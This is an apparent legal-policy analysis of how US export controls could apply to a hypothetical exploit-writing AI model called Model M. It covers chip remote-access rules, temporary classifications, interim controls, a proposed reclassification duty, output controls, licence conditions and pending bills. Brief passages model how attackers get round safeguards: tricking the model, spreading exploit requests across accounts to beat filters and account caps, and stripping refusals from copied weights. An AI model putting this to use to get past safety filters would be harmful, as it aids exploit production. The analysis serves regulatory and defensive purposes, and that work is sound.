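The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips shows how BIS can write an end-use control for a service. The licence requirement applies if a data centre gives, or will give, companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or the other restricted places access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among sites that work as one.

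In the earlier illustration, training Model M took 100 days on 20,000 of these chips. With 757 chips, just under the threshold, the same training would take more than seven years. The threshold would make it very hard for a Chinese company to train a model like Model M on rented chips, but 757 chips are enough to run or fine-tune one.

BIS has also made ignorance less useful as a defence. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

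The rule also covers changes after delivery. The exporter must warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use needs BIS's permission (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but does not get a licence within the 90 days.

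The rule does not cover chips in US data centres, because those chips have not been exported. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, if the parties report the arrangement to BIS. Holland & Knight quotes the requirement that these systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, so even this end-use control depends partly on designed function.

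BIS also says that a 2023 rule already restricted chips exported for data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company. It advises companies that broke the rule because they read it more narrowly to disclose their violations. An AI developer could face a similar dispute if BIS announced a new reading of an existing entry and applied it to past sales.

BIS could write a comparable rule for hosted models, based on how many tokens a provider processes for restricted customers. But the provider would have to screen millions of accounts, whereas a company selling hundreds of advanced chips can question each data centre. A usage limit would also be more useful against distillation than against exploits. It would do little to stop users from producing exploits, because Model M takes an average of 20 attempts to produce one, and an ordinary account could make that many in an afternoon.

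### Temporary classification

If BIS wants to control Model M itself, its quickest way to add an entry is the temporary 0Y521 series, in which the Y stands for the product group (software goes in 0D521). BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), which created the series, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commerce Department decides that an unlisted item warrants control, and the Defense and State departments agree.
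2. BIS publishes a final rule without proposing it first, since advance warning could let exporters ship the item before the control begins.
3. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS judges applications case by case.
4. During the first year, the government tries to propose a control to the relevant international group, or decides that another classification suits the item better.
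5. After one year the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS has reclassified it or extended the control.

BIS can extend the control for two more one-year periods if the government has submitted an international proposal. The under secretary who runs BIS can extend it again for national security or foreign policy reasons.

An exporter has no duty to ask whether an unlisted product belongs in the series, because the government is responsible for finding such items. Once BIS has listed an item, the exporter cannot use the ordinary appeals process. If BIS published an entry for Model M in January 2027, the developer would need licences from then on, but its earlier sales would not violate the new entry.

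The government has used the series as intended at least once. In August 2016, BIS added targets for producing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. BIS says that within a year the government proposed a longer-term control to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports. Other entries have expired. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray microscopes, with an expiry date of November 2016. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked on 25 June 2026 while the Anthropic order was in force, listed no AI model.

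Like the June letter, an entry in the series that named Model M would leave out its rivals, but BIS can also use a broader description. When BIS created the series, a commenter suggested that some software would need a performance-based description, and BIS replied that it had experience describing software objectively. For a model, BIS would still have to settle the testing questions that any entry based on measured capability raises.

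The time limits may suit AI better than they suit nuclear equipment. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by only about half a year. By the time the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members consider a proposal, foreign buyers might be able to download an equivalent of Model M. An entry that expires after a year unless officials act would at least make them review it.

### Interim controls under the 2018 statute

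The Commerce Department's other way to act quickly is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which covers "emerging and foundational technologies". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out that the act defines neither term, so BIS has considerable room to argue that a new model fits one of them.

The procedure is more restrictive. In FindLaw's text, the department can control technology "identified pursuant to" an interagency process that includes public comment. On a plain reading, this power lets the department impose controls faster but doesn't speed up the identification that comes first, although no court has ruled on the point.

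Section 4817 sets no expiry date for an interim control. The State Department must propose an identified technology to the relevant international groups, and if a group has not listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether to keep the US control. The section cannot be used to control "informational materials", which sanctions law also exempts. If a court decided that a model's answers were such materials, interim controls on those answers would fail, though a control on the model's weights might survive.

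### A duty to reclassify

US export law imposes no general duty to re-examine a product when someone learns something new about it. An exporter must classify each shipment correctly on the day it leaves, but if no entry depends on a model's ability to write exploits, Model M's developer can repeat the review and reach EAR99 again. A duty to reclassify would therefore need to be paired with a capability-based entry. The last column of this table is a proposal.

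| Question | US law in December 2026 | What a new duty could require |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review? | BIS advises one when the list changes. For advanced chips, a change in who uses them can create a licence requirement | A repeatable test result above a published level, whoever obtains it |
| Who must act? | The exporter or, for chips already abroad, the operator or other party making the transfer | The developer, as soon as it obtains or receives the result |
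| How soon? | Before the next export, with 90 days for existing data centres under the chip rule | Notice to BIS within three days and a provisional classification within 30 |
| What about copies abroad? | A lawful export stays lawful, but a later re-export or change of user may need a licence | The developer warns every holder it can identify and stops sending updates |

The event that starts the duty has to be stronger evidence than a single dramatic demonstration. Suppose the duty began when a model wrote at least two working exploits in 100 independent attempts. Model M would meet that condition about 96% of the time, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would meet it about 0.5% of the time. The developer could repeat the test within its 30 days.

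Outside researchers would need a way to send results to BIS directly, so that the duty did not depend on the developer's own testing. The rule should also protect developers that tested honestly from penalties for sales made before the discovery. Otherwise, a company that reported a new ability could be giving prosecutors evidence about its past exports.

Any such duty would be weakest for copies already abroad. If BIS listed Model M after a customer in Brazil had lawfully received the weights, the customer could need permission to send them to another country. But the customer would still have its copy, and the listing alone would not make continued use in Brazil an export.

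### Controlling particular answers

BIS could leave Model M unlisted but require a licence for answers that contain controlled technology, as existing law arguably does already. The State Department could do the same for answers that contain technical data about weapons. Just Security argues that a developer could be liable for such an answer even if a user had tricked the model into giving it, because civil penalties do not require proof of fault.

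Reviewing every answer this way would be impractical. Just Security notes that classifying technical information usually takes an expert hours, and that the result depends on who receives the information and whether it has already been published. If Model M gave 10 million answers a day and each review took two hours, reviewing them all would require 2.5 million experts working eight-hour days. If an automatic filter sent only one answer in 10,000 to reviewers, 250 experts could do the work, but the company would be relying on the filter not to miss answers that need review.

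For this reason, Just Security recommends focusing on the most sensitive subjects and considering what foreign models can already provide. For developers' foreign employees, it suggests the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, which combine staff screening, access limits and records of use. These plans are more realistic for a few thousand employees than for millions of customers.

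An output control would generally not restrict a finished exploit from Model M, because the exploit is EAR99 under present rules. BIS would first have to reclassify finished exploits, which would also affect security researchers who exchange them without using AI.

### Making a licence depend on safeguards

BIS already attaches conditions to some chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), a Chinese recipient of certain chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also certify that the recipient has shown adequate security procedures, according to the rule's summary.

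A licence for hosted access to Model M could similarly require filters, customer checks and monitoring. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests for exploits and the model succeeds on 5% of those that get through. Each request then has a 0.05% chance of producing a working exploit, so an attacker needs an average of 2,000 requests instead of 20. If the company closed every account after 50 such requests, each account would have about a 2.5% chance of success. An attacker could open more accounts, but that would take time and give the company more suspicious activity to detect.

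The company can also improve the filter next week without asking its customers to install anything, and BIS can make continued access depend on that improvement. A better filter can reduce the number of exploits customers obtain in future, although it cannot recall those they already have.

Weights are different because a recipient can copy them and remove the refusals on a computer the developer cannot reach. A licence could forbid this, and BIS could punish a recipient it caught, but the developer could not switch the copy off or tell how many more existed. If the developer ran Model M in a foreign data centre and kept sole control of the weights, it could still change the safeguards. A licence might reasonably treat that arrangement more like hosted access, with added protection against theft.

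These conditions apply only once someone needs a licence. Model M's developer has no reason to apply for one while the model is EAR99, unless an end-use control covers a particular sale. Safeguard conditions can make a late classification less disruptive, because foreign customers may keep their access, but they cannot replace classification.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could avoid the question of classification by giving the government a separate power over models. As of 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

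The proposals differ in when the government would act and how much it would demand. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

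If the government had the power to block Model M, it would not need to treat an API answer as an export or find a military-intelligence risk. It could also protect people in the United States, where export licensing does not restrict use of the model. The difference could be largest for open weights. Export rules stop applying once a developer publishes the weights, whereas an approval requirement would apply before publication, when the government could still prevent the release.

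Approval before release would work for Model M only if the law treated it as an advanced model and the evaluators found its exploits. If they made only one or two attempts, they could miss the ability, as the developer did. Evaluators inside the company might run better tests, and the power to block a model could still be used if the ability were discovered late.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would remove one advantage of saying a result was unintended. But if a customer deliberately asks Model M for an exploit and uses it, a court might regard the attack as the customer's action and not the model's, so the provision might not apply.

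Blocking or approving a model would not by itself give it an ECCN. An approved model could remain EAR99, or still need an export licence under some other rule. BIS, which is in the same department as the new regulator, would still have to write any capability-based entry, but it could use the regulator's evaluations as evidence.
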